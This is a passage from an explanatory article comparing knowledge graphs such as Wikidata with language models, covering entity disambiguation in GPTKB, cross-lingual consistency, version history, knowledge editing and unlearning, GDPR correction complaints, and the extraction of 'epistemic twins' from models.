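3. **Second pass.** The program now looks only at entities with exactly the same label and selects the five whose descriptions are most similar. GPT-5-mini compares the descriptions and either finds a match or confirms that the thing is new.

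The second pass is for names that many things share. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", one per university, and the first pass can't show the model all of them. Hu and colleagues tested a smaller graph built without the second pass. Of 100 things that should have become new entities, the program wrongly merged five into existing ones. In 22 of 100 merges, the graph already contained a further duplicate.

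Another problem is that running many decisions at once can create duplicate entities. If "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" both come up for the first time and the program handles them simultaneously, it can't match one to the other, so it creates a new entity for each. The program therefore groups similar names and initially handles one from each group at a time. Once it has processed a name more than 50 times, it handles that name's remaining occurrences in parallel.

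The full run reduced 2,316,275 labels to 1,592,185 entities. The United States alone had 128 names. In the opposite direction, the process separated 131,990 entities that shared 41,275 labels, which a graph based on names would have conflated. The researchers then checked 100 cases of each kind by hand:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged a mention with an entity of the same name | 98% |
| Merged a mention with an entity under a different name | 91% |
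| Kept two entities with the same name apart | 100% |
| Left no duplicate under a similar name | 95% |

With 100 cases, the true rate behind the 91 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 95 per cent. The last figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers looked for duplicates only among the 20 entities with the most similar labels, which could miss pairs such as "The Big Apple" and "New York City". Merges of relations and classes were somewhat less accurate, at 89 and 87 per cent correct. Some relations also had part of the fact built into their names, such as "distanceToDresden", because the model was allowed to invent its own schema.

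The wrong merges often involve closely related things. The process merged Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century Duke of Urbino, with a Holy Roman Empress of the same name who lived a century later. A query for the empress's children could then return the duke.

Such errors also affect counts. When Hu and colleagues used names as identifiers, the graph contained 365 members of the Eurozone. Disambiguation reduced this to 30, but the Eurozone has 21 members. Part of the remaining excess comes from confusion between countries and their governments.

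The companion paper *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a website where users can inspect how the process reached each decision, including the candidates for each match and the prompt that the model received. The site shows, for instance, that "The Big Apple" became a name for New York City because of a triple that contrasts it with the Emerald City. Users can therefore trace the merge, but the triple still has no outside source.

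*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) adapts the method so that anyone can build such a graph, choosing both the topic and the model. In the paper's tests, which used smaller open models for disambiguation, 78 per cent of merges were correct, and 82 per cent of the items marked as new had no match among the candidates. The samples had only 61 and 55 cases, so both figures could be off by more than ten points. They are still low enough to suggest that the accuracy of GPTKB 2.0 depends partly on its stronger models.

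GPTKB Studio lets users require names to be more similar before the program considers merging two entities. In a graph about ancient Babylon, the stricter setting raised the share of correct merges from 73 to 87 per cent, but the graph grew from 662 entities to 1,104, largely because of duplicates. Some cases have no clear answer at any setting. For example, Soraya Taheri is a character in both the novel *The Kite Runner* and its film adaptation, and whether she should be one entity or two depends on what the graph is for.

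### The same model in different languages

Wikidata's items don't depend on language. "Munich", "München" and the Italian "Monaco di Baviera" are all labels for Q1726, and when an editor records a new mayor, the statement is available to readers of every language. In Italian, plain "Monaco" can mean Munich or the principality, but each place has its own item number.

A model's answers can change with the language of the question. Giordano and colleagues had the same Gemma 4 model write out what it knew about San Francisco, and it produced 63,900 statements in Spanish and 51,200 in English. The difference shows that a graph built from one language is an incomplete record of the model. It doesn't show that the model knows more in Spanish, because the counts include wrong statements.

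*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four models by asking each question 20 times in each language, translating the answers into English and comparing how often each answer occurred. It found the models' behaviour across languages "systematically unstable". Repeating the questions matters because some differences are due to chance. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that answers vary more from run to run in languages with less training text, and that answers differ between languages more often for rarer facts.

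Part of the disagreement between languages comes from how models handle names. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether models could translate the names of the subjects and objects in a set of facts. Models that translated them better also answered more consistently across languages. Adding the subject's English name to a prompt in another language made the answers more accurate and more consistent, which suggests that the models often had the fact but failed to connect it to the name in the other language.

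Further training also helps, though the gains don't always carry over. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 60,000 Wikidata facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on the kind of questions used in training, but not the most consistent answers. The method that most improved consistency failed to transfer to free-text answers. A third method, which pools rewards across languages, transferred best to free text and to languages outside the training set, at least for the model that was already multilingual.

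## Correcting a fact and keeping a history of versions

An editor can record a new mayor in Wikidata by changing one item, but a developer making the same change in a language model has to alter weights that also encode many other facts.

Timing matters when correcting a fact in either a knowledge graph or a model's weights. Krause won Munich's mayoral run-off on 22 March 2026 with 56.3 per cent of the vote, according to the city's official results, *Amtliche Endergebnisse der Stimmen zur Oberbürgermeister-Stichwahl vom 22.03.2026* (City of Munich, 2026), but he did not take office until 1 May. The statement naming his predecessor as mayor was still correct for those 40 days, and changing it on election night would have introduced an error.

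### Changing the mayor in a graph

On 1 May, a Wikidata editor would make four changes to the item for Munich:

1. Add a statement with the value Krause, the start date 1 May 2026 and a reference.
2. Give that statement preferred rank.
3. Add the end date 30 April 2026 to Reiter's statement.
4. Return Reiter's statement to normal rank.

The statement about Reiter stays because it is true for its period. He had held the office since 2014, according to Scene Magazine's *Munich elects its first openly gay mayor in historic Green Party victory*. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* reserves deprecated rank for statements that were never correct. Under the same guideline, editors keep a sourced error but mark it deprecated so that nobody adds it again in good faith.

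Because old statements keep their dates, the current graph can answer questions about the past. This query asks who was mayor at the start of 2020:

```
SELECT ?mayor WHERE {
  wd:Q1726 p:P6 ?s .
  ?s ps:P6 ?mayor ; pq:P580 ?start .
  OPTIONAL { ?s pq:P582 ?end . }
  BIND("2020-01-01T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime AS ?day)
  FILTER(?start <= ?day && (!BOUND(?end) || ?end >= ?day))
}
```

If an editor had forgotten the third step above, the same query for June 2026 would return both Reiter and Krause.

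Saving the changes creates a new revision, a timestamped version of the whole item. *Leveraging Wikidata's edit history in knowledge graph refinement tasks* (2022) lists what each revision records besides its content: its own number, the number of the previous revision, the time, the editor's name and any comment. The difference between two successive revisions is a diff. For the new mayor, leaving out the reference, it looks roughly like this:

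```
- Reiter's statement, rank, preferred
+ Reiter's statement, rank, normal
+ Reiter's statement, end time, 30 April 2026
+ Munich, head of government, Krause's statement
+ Krause's statement, value, Dominik Krause
+ Krause's statement, start time, 1 May 2026
+ Krause's statement, rank, preferred
```

In *Wikidated 1.0*, Schmelzeisen, Dima and Staab (2021) converted Wikidata's history into sets of deleted and added triples like these. If someone later replaces Krause with a joke, another editor can revert the change. The software then saves a new revision with the earlier content, and the joke stays in the history next to the name of the account that added it.

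The qualifiers give the period in which Reiter was mayor, and the revisions give the period in which Wikidata listed him as mayor. A reader who wants to know why a program still answered "Reiter" on 10 May needs the revision dates.

### Searching old versions

Anyone can open an old revision of a single item, but it is much harder to query the whole graph as it stood on a past date, which *Machine Knowledge* (2020) calls time-travel search.

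Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) report in *WiDiff* that Wikidata's JSON and RDF downloads contain only the latest state of each item. The full history is available only in XML files, which in June 2025 took up 2.2 terabytes compressed and held 2.3 billion revisions of 121 million items. Each revision is a complete copy of the item, so a program has to compare successive copies to find out what changed. Their tool took about six days to do this and produced a 4.43-terabyte database of changes. An earlier project's SPARQL endpoint for the history, which covered only direct claims, is no longer online.

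A versioned graph store can keep full copies of the graph, a log of changes, or a mixture. Full copies are easy to query, but Wikidata receives at least 300 edits a minute, so nobody could keep one copy per edit. A log takes less space, but a program must replay it to reconstruct the graph as it was on a given day. Dated snapshots are the usual compromise. DBpedia publishes one every four months, which gives people a fixed version to cite, but an error that someone adds and removes between snapshots does not appear in either.

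A list of differences between versions can also be hard to interpret. *MQuAKE* (2023), a test of knowledge editing in language models, compared Wikidata snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023 to find facts that had changed in the world. Most of the differences were changes in classification, such as the French *Encyclopédie* going from "encyclopedia" to "written work". The researchers had to select six relations by hand to find real changes, such as the British head of government changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.

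The history also doesn't always explain an edit. Cortés and colleagues studied 31 million actively edited items, excluding scholarly articles and astronomical objects, and found that only 35 per cent of deprecations and 4 per cent of preferred ranks included a reason. References also lack lasting identifiers, so a corrected reference appears in their data as a deletion and an addition, with no link between them.

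### Vandalism and late updates

In 2017 someone changed Bulgaria's national anthem in Wikidata to "Despacito", a pop song, and iPhones gave that answer to people who asked. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to motivate a new vandalism detector. Wikidata receives ten edits a second, too many for its volunteer patrollers to read, so software ranks edits by how likely someone is to revert them. The new detector turns each change into text, scores it with a small language model and combines the score with data about the editor and the edit.

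To catch 99 per cent of the vandalism in the test data, patrollers would have to read 29 per cent of the edits, compared with 55 per cent using the system then in operation. Edits counted as vandalism if someone had reverted them, so vandalism that nobody noticed was left out. An experienced editor then judged a separate sample of 755 edits, for which the figure was 30 per cent.

Out-of-date statements are harder to spot because there is no suspicious edit to notice. *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reports that facts in Wikidata lagged behind Wikipedia by 69 days on average in a sample of queries. Ages, populations and net worths were among the facts that most often went stale. A statement that names Reiter as mayor of Munich without an end date looks the same whether he is still in office or has left and nobody has updated it. If the reference includes the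 date on which someone last read the source, that date can hint at which is true.

### Three ways to change a model

A developer whose model finished training before May 2026 can retrain it, fine-tune it or edit it. Retraining repeats the whole training run with newer texts. It is the most expensive option, and the data will still include twelve years of articles that name Reiter as mayor unless someone removes them. Fine-tuning on a few new texts is much cheaper, but the model may learn them too narrowly and forget other things.

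Knowledge editing computes a change to selected weights so that the model states a different fact. The best-known methods are ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 along with causal tracing, and its successor MEMIT, which handles many facts at once. Both treat a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory, in which the layer's second weight matrix, W, turns a key k into a value v:

v = Wk

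To edit the mayor of Munich, the program goes through three steps:

1. It runs the model on prompts about Munich and records the key that the layer computes at the last token of the city's name.
2. It searches for a value v* that would make the model continue "The mayor of Munich is" with "Dominik Krause".
3. It changes W so that this key produces something close to v*, while other keys keep producing what they did before.

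The third step has an exact solution. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, give a formula that, without an extra term of their own, reduces to

Δ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λΣ)⁻¹

and the new matrix is W + Δ. K contains the keys of the facts to edit, one per column. R is the gap between the values the editor wants and the ones the layer now produces, V* − WK. Σ describes which directions the keys of ordinary text occupy, and λ sets how strongly the formula protects them. In words, the update closes the gap for the chosen keys and avoids directions that other text uses heavily.

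Editing one fact can also change others. Suppose, as a toy case, that keys have only two numbers, λ is close to zero and Σ treats all directions alike. The update for a single key k is then R kᵀ / (kᵀk). If Munich's key is (2, 1), then kᵀk = 5. A key of (1, 2), which might belong to Nuremberg, has a dot product of 4 with Munich's key, so its value shifts by four fifths of the change meant for Munich. A key of (−1, 2) has a dot product of zero, so its value doesn't change. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which makes it easier to keep facts separate, but they are rarely exactly perpendicular.

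### Whether the consequences follow

Once Krause has replaced Reiter as mayor of Munich in a knowledge graph, a query for the mayor's party returns the Greens instead of the SPD, without any other edit. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a language model also updates the answers that depend on it. The table shows their six tests applied to the Munich example.

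| Test | Result if the edit worked |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Krause governs Munich, when asked from his side |
| Composition with facts about the new value | The mayor's party is the Greens |
| Composition with facts about another subject | Krause is mayor of the city where the Ukrainian Free University is |
| Alias | Krause is also the mayor of "München" |
| Preservation | Reiter and Ude remain among those who have held the office |
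| Relation specificity | Munich is still in Bavaria |

One study built a set of 5,000 edits and used it to test three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but often failed to change other facts that followed from it. Larger models did better. A baseline that left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt beat all three methods.

Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *K-Edit*, measured how editing a model's facts affects its accuracy on questions that require several steps. Before any edit, GPT-J answered 43.4 per cent of these questions correctly, judged by the original facts. After edits with MEMIT, it answered 8.1 per cent correctly, judged by the new facts. An edited model could state that Rishi Sunak was prime minister and that his wife was Akshata Murty, yet still name Boris Johnson's wife as the prime minister's spouse.

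Their remedy takes an edit's consequences from a knowledge graph and edits those in as well. For Munich, it would add an edit that completes "The party of the mayor of Munich is" with "the Greens". This raised the score to 14.5 per cent. When they left out the links that the test questions used, the score was 11.5 per cent, so about half of the gain extended to consequences that nobody had edited in. That is encouraging, but the model still failed on most questions.

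Newer methods have improved on this, though it is hard to tell by how much. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a score 9.4 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the strongest earlier method on questions of two to four steps. The test had only 200 questions, and every method was given the other changed facts in each chain. For an edit to count as successful, the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes the consensus in the field as being that edits generalize poorly, though it questions whether the cause is the task itself or the way researchers have approached it.

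### Edits under realistic conditions

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines the three measures researchers usually use to score an edit. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, generalization is whether it still does when the question is rephrased, and specificity is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Early methods scored close to 100 per cent on efficacy.

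Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from how the tests were set up. They used editing to correct answers that a model had got wrong, then let it answer freely. For Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the usual tests.

The usual tests can overstate how well an edit worked, partly because they feed the model the correct answer word by word. A model that has to produce "Dominik Krause" is given "Dominik" before it has to predict "Krause", even if it would have started with "Dieter". The tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so they miss any errors that follow. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name over and over. With prompts that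 contained only the question, letting the answers run to their natural end cut ROME's success on Llama-3-8b from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent.

Those experiments tested one edit at a time and reset the model after each. Facts change one after another, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row on three models. A simple form of fine-tuning still worked for 40.5 per cent of the edits, while the other methods averaged 9.3 per cent. The models also answered only 21.3 per cent of unrelated questions correctly on average. One method, GRACE, keeps its edits in a separate module and left every unrelated answer intact, but only about 2 per cent of its edits appeared in free-form answers.

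Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, repeated the exercise with five combinations of model and method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although the standard measure of edit success remained at 100 per cent. That measure probably gives much higher scores than the one Yang and colleagues used because it compares the probabilities of two given answers, which a badly damaged model can still rank correctly.

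Editing can also damage a model in ways that its MMLU score doesn't reveal. Cautious fine-tuning on the 1,000 facts left a Qwen model's score unchanged at 62.75 per cent. Anand then tested the model on facts that nobody had edited, giving it three retrieved documents for each question: one correct, one outdated and one misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent before the edits to 47.1 after fine-tuning, or to 45.4 when MEMIT was used instead. This was a deliberate stress test, since real searches seldom return such an even mix, but the result is a concern for developers who hope to combine edited weights with retrieval.

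The latest methods can handle more edits. ManiEdit adds a term to the formula above that keeps each new update away from the keys of earlier edits. After 500 edits with long passages of text, the model stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of its original scores on most general tests, while older methods failed after 100 to 200. But 500 is few compared with the 300 to 1,100 edits Wikidata receives every minute, even if only a small share of those are new facts. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) collected 500,000 questions from about six months of changes in Wikidata, and found that retrieval, or repeated fine-tuning combined with merging the resulting models, can outperform editing at that scale.

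### Deleting a fact

Deleting a statement from Wikidata removes it from the current graph and from the results of new queries, but it remains in the item's history and in copies downloaded before the deletion. Administrators can hide an old revision from the public, but they can't remove the statement from downloaded copies.

The equivalent for a model is unlearning, where the goal is to produce the weights the model would have had without certain texts in its training data. Retraining without those texts achieves this exactly. Methods that need less computation typically run the training step in reverse, so that the unwanted text becomes less probable, and add a second objective to preserve the model's performance on other text.

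Experiments from 2024 suggest that unlearning methods often hide facts instead of removing them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger took models that had been through unlearning and fine-tuned them on some of the facts they were meant to have lost. They then tested the models on other such facts that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so most of the facts must still have been in the weights.

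In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe an even simpler way to bring facts back. After unlearning with methods designed to protect the rest of the model, 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge remained. Compressing the models by rounding their weights to 4 bits raised the share to 83 per cent. Such methods change each weight only slightly, so the old and new weights often round to the same value. Newer methods may resist both tricks.

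### Versions of a model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Its developer can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and anyone with a copy can then check that its weights are identical to the original's. In this respect, a checkpoint is as easy to identify and cite as a snapshot of a graph.

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's gives billions of small numbers, none of them labelled with a fact such as who is mayor of Munich. To find out which facts changed, people have to put the same questions to both models, and they will miss any change they didn't ask about.

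Even a complete record of an edit is hard to interpret. Anand saved the exact changes that MEMIT had made to five layers and applied them one at a time. Each layer's change alone had almost no effect on how much the model relied on documents versus its own memory, but all five together had a large effect, which the separate effects didn't add up to.

Such a record allows a simple revert, because subtracting Δ restores the old weights, but this works cleanly only for the most recent edit. The formula computes each gap R from the current weights, which include all earlier edits, so removing an early edit can disturb later ones. A Wikidata editor, by contrast, can undo the change of mayor without affecting an unrelated statement added the next day.

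Users of hosted models have even less control, because the company keeps the weights and decides how long to offer each model. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 used in many published experiments. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't give outsiders access to them.

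### The right to rectification

Under Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. The operator of a knowledge graph can do this easily by finding the statement, changing it and showing the diff.

In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb tested the rule on ChatGPT by complaining to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts with the person's name, but this would also have blocked everything else about the person.

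A second complaint, in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had invented a story that he was convicted of murdering two of his children, and mixed it with correct details about his family and home town. By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb still asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, because the false information might still be inside it. Blocking a name or adding web search changes the answer without changing the weights.

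Whether that is enough depends partly on whether weights contain personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they don't, and that people can therefore demand corrections to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, however, said in December 2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, considering, among other things, how likely it is that someone could extract the data from it.

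## Turning a model's knowledge into a graph

A regulator can check whether a model makes false claims about someone by prompting it with that person's name, but has no list of the other people it might make false claims about. Tests of factual knowledge have the same limit, because a fixed set of questions reveals only what its designers thought to ask. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. For example, most of LAMA's questions came from 41 Wikidata relations, so the test could reveal little about what else BERT had learned.

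They tried to avoid it by prompting GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write out what it could about one thing after another. Researchers call this process materialization. The output included 342,000 triples about historical significance, 84,000 about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies. They found no Wikidata property for any of these subjects.

### The case for epistemic twins

In *Epistemic Twins*, Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should build large, readable approximations of models' knowledge, called epistemic twins. Researchers now either test a model on set tasks or trace its outputs back to particular weights, and both approaches find only what someone knew to look for. People could browse a twin before deciding what to ask. For example, an auditor could list every mayor in the twin and compare the list with recent election results, including those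 from towns the auditor had never heard of.

Giordano and colleagues propose that developers eventually publish a twin with each model, much as they now publish model cards, short documents on a model's intended uses and limits. Auditing a twin reveals little about the model unless the two closely resemble each other, which depends on the extraction method.

### The extraction loop

The program works like a web crawler, but it follows names from triple to triple instead of links from page to page:

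1. Choose a seed, the first thing to ask about, and put it in a queue.
2. Take the next thing from the queue and prompt the model for everything it can state about it, as triples.
3. Classify each object as a named thing, such as a city, or a plain value, such as a year.
4. Add each named thing to the queue, unless it is already there or the program has dealt with it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty or the run reaches a limit.
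6. Consolidate the result by merging different names for the same thing, relation or class.

Suppose someone seeds the loop with Munich and uses a model whose training ended before May 2026. The first two rounds might look like this (the triples are illustrative):

| Round | Triple | Object | Change to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Munich, founded in, 1158 | Plain value | None |
| 1 | Munich, mayor, Dieter Reiter | Named thing | Add Reiter |
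| 1 | Munich, sister city, Harare | Named thing | Add Harare |
| 2 | Dieter Reiter, in office since, 2014 | Plain value | None |
| 2 | Dieter Reiter, member of, SPD | Named thing | Add SPD |
| 2 | Dieter Reiter, works in, München | Named thing | None, if the program recognises Munich |
| 2 | Harare, country, Zimbabwe | Named thing | Add Zimbabwe |
| 2 | Harare, sister city, Munich | Named thing | None |

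The queue now contains the SPD and Zimbabwe. If the program fails to recognise "München" as Munich, it will prompt for the city a second time and store many facts twice. Krause is not in the graph yet and will enter it only if a later triple mentions him, perhaps as deputy mayor. The model might answer a direct question about him correctly, but the program never prompts for anyone no triple has named.

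The choice of seed matters little, because general knowledge is densely connected. The GPTKB runs start from Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. The first run reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

When prompted for "everything" without a hint about the expected number of triples, models returned similar numbers for Einstein and for obscure people. The GPTKB prompt therefore suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It also tells the model to return an empty list for unknown subjects. In the first run, the model did so for about half of the 5.8 million names.

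Early attempts to classify the objects drifted into translations and other linguistic trivia, because the usual software for spotting names is designed for whole sentences. Hu and colleagues had the language model classify the objects instead. GPTKB 2.0 also gives the model the triple that each object came from. An object such as "01099" cannot be classified without its triple, because it is a postcode in a triple about a district of Dresden and a band in a triple about one of the band's members.

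In the first GPTKB, consolidation came after the crawl. The model had invented 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". The program compared each name with all the more common ones and merged it into the most similar if the similarity, on a scale up to 1, exceeded a threshold:

threshold = 1.4 × log f(r) ÷ log f(max), kept between 0.75 and 0.95

Here f(r) is the number of triples that use the relation, and f(max) is the number for the most common relation. If the most common relation occurs three million times, a relation with 100 uses has a threshold of 0.75, one with 10,000 uses has 0.86, and one with 100,000 has 0.95. Rare names therefore merge more easily, which makes sense because they are more often stray variants. Merging left 567,000 relations, and the same method reduced 103,000 classes to 4,715. GPTKB 2.0 merges names during the crawl, so it explores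 the same thing under two names less often.

### From two steps to millions of things

*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with a program called LMCRAWL, which used many prompts to a version of GPT-3 for each entity. For Barack Obama, it first prompted the model for the relations that apply to him, then separately for the objects of each relation. It also tried several wordings of each relation and kept an object only if at least two wordings produced it.

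The prompts included questions that GPT-3 had got wrong, paired with the answer "Don't know", to discourage guessing. Cohen and colleagues built graphs from 140 seeds but stopped two steps from each. Going further would have cost more, and a wrong object in one step leads to more wrong triples in the next.

GPTKB replaced the separate questions with a single prompt per entity, which made much larger graphs practical. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

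| Project | Model | Things | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCRAWL (2023) | GPT-3 | – | About 70 per two-step graph in one test |
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million |
| GPTKB Studio (2026), largest run | Gemma 4 26B | 29,423 | 223,237 |

GPTKB 2.0 is smaller than its predecessors, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 holds fewer facts than GPT-4.1. The runs stopped at different points, and disambiguation itself shrinks a graph. In tests on ancient Babylon with a single model, Giordano and colleagues got an average of 9,533 triples about 1,561 things without disambiguation and 5,191 triples about 662 things with it.

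GPTKB Studio, released in November 2026, runs the loop in a browser. Users choose the model, topic, seed and language, and can set limits on size, depth, time and cost. The largest run covered Germany, started from Berlin and ended by itself. Users can watch the queue during a run. In a healthy run it grows and then drains, while in a faulty one it keeps growing and the log fills with near-identical names.

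### Whether the loop ends

The first two large runs, GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5, stopped only because they hit a limit of ten layers, where a layer is everything the program reaches in the same number of steps from the seed. They therefore did not show whether the loop would ever finish by itself, or whether a model would keep inventing things for the program to ask about.

Giordano and Razniewski studied this in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) on three small topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, Germany's main share index. They told the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic. They ran each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini under identical settings, and all 30 runs finished within about three hours. They then varied one setting at a time on the Babylon topic.

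| What varied between Babylon runs | Runs finished | Things per run, on average | Overlap in names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 0.33 |
| Seed | 10 of 10 | 1,683 | 0.33 |
| Random choice of words switched on | 10 of 10 | 1,706 | 0.32 |
| Language of the prompt | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 0.06, after translation |
| Model | 6 of 12 | 1,122 (finished runs) | 0.27 (finished runs) |

The researchers stopped the Italian, German and French runs after 96 hours, before they had finished. GPT-4.1-mini kept producing slightly different names for things already in the graph. For example, after "governo di Elam" (government of Elam), it produced "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (government of Elam during the Babylonian period). Each variant counted as new and led to another prompt.

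Three of the six models never finished either. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had reached 440,000 things and 2.5 million triples, most of them invented. It made up codes that look like Wikidata's and strayed off topic to the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken, a small European model, often broke the required format and kept lengthening names such as "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", with each added syllable counted as a new thing. DeepSeek-R1 treated phrases like "section of Babylon" as names. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that whether a run ends depends partly on how readily the model invents facts.

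Later tests suggest that whether a run finishes depends on the combination of model and settings. In the tests for GPTKB Studio, Llama 3.3 finished the Babylon topic in both German and Italian, even without disambiguation, so neither language in itself prevents a run from finishing. In the 2025 study, gpt-oss-120b finished in about an hour with 5,689 triples. In the newer tests without disambiguation, where a different model classified the names, it produced 53,136 triples before a six-hour limit stopped it.

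An unrestricted run might still never end, because a single topic that leads the model to keep making things up could prolong it indefinitely. The Babylon runs took about 20 layers, so Giordano and Razniewski expect a topic to be complete about 20 layers after a run first reaches it. By that estimate, ten layers were too few to complete even the topics closest to Vannevar Bush.

### Whether it gives the same graph twice

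The overlap in the table is the number of names that two runs share, divided by the number of different names across both. An overlap of 0.33 therefore means that a third of all the names appear in both runs. Two runs of 1,670 names each would share about 830 names, or half of each run.

The graphs varied much less in size than in content. The number of things in them typically differed by about 12 per cent between identical Babylon runs. Runs with the wording fixed as far as the software allows overlapped only slightly more than runs with random word choice.

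Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but that the model expresses it in different ways. Their examples only partly support this. Of 1,060 names that appeared in the first run but not the second, just 152 had a close match in the second run under another spelling. Names were most often missing because the second run had never produced the entity that led to them, and one such gap can exclude everything that would have followed from it.

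Individual entries varied just as much. The model produced 14 triples about King Hammurabi in one run and 40 in another, and the 40 included all 14. It produced triples about the Celestial Bull, a mythical beast, in only two runs out of ten. The triples were more stable for well-known things, with an overlap of 0.51 for the quarter of names with the most statements in Wikidata, compared with 0.22 for names that Wikidata lacks.

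Repeating the extraction helps to separate stable results from the rest. When the researchers kept only names that occurred in all three runs of one set, and compared them with names filtered the same way from three other runs, 75 per cent had a close match, up from 58 per cent for single runs. For the graphs they published, they kept triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. GPTKB 2.0 comes from a single run, so it can't be checked this way.

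### What the graph represents

Researchers usually describe an extracted graph as a lower bound on what the model holds, and there is good evidence that models hold more than they write out. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured how well three models ranked the possible answers to a question, once from their outputs and once from their internal computation. The internal method always found more knowledge, by 40 per cent on average.

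The amount extracted also depends heavily on how one prompts the model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, prompted Llama 3.1 405B for statements about three areas of machine learning. Repeatedly asking "What else?" soon produced little new. Dividing each area into subfields, dividing those again and asking about the smallest ones produced about 20 times as many distinct, valid statements. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the total to both the model and the procedure. The statements include methods and principles as well as facts, so the factor of 20 may not apply to triples.

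The term "lower bound" can also mislead in the other direction. It holds for facts that a model produces reliably, but a graph also contains triples that the model produced once and might not produce again, like those about the Celestial Bull. A twin can therefore omit much of a model's knowledge and still include claims that the model would seldom produce in conversation.

The prompt affects the resulting graph. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to one of these numbers. Both numbers appear in the prompt as examples, so the number of triples is a poor measure of how much the model could state about an entity. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) compared six prompt formats, some of which required the vocabulary of Wikidata or of Schema.org, a standard for describing web pages. With a fixed vocabulary, the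 model's statements were more accurate but covered fewer of the facts in the reference texts.

Other text in the prompt can also affect a model's answers. In *"Merge Conflicts!"*, Qian, Zhao and Wu (2023) showed that a false sentence at the start of a conversation can change a model's later answers, even to questions the sentence doesn't directly concern. GPTKB 2.0 generates descriptions to tell things apart and includes them in later prompts about those things, so a wrong description could distort all the triples that follow from it.

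A graph also represents only one version of a model. The graph from GPT-5.1 will still list Reiter as mayor after newer models have learned about Krause, and updating it means running the extraction again. This is an advantage for historians of AI. Hu and colleagues point out that companies withdraw closed models, and the graph may then be among the few records of what a model produced.

Subtracting the weights of two model versions cannot show which facts changed between them. Comparing their twins might, but most differences between two single-run twins could be accidents of the extraction. The Babylon runs with different models overlapped by 0.27, hardly less than the 0.33 between runs of the same model. A suspicious difference is therefore worth checking by asking both models the question several times.

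### An address without a source

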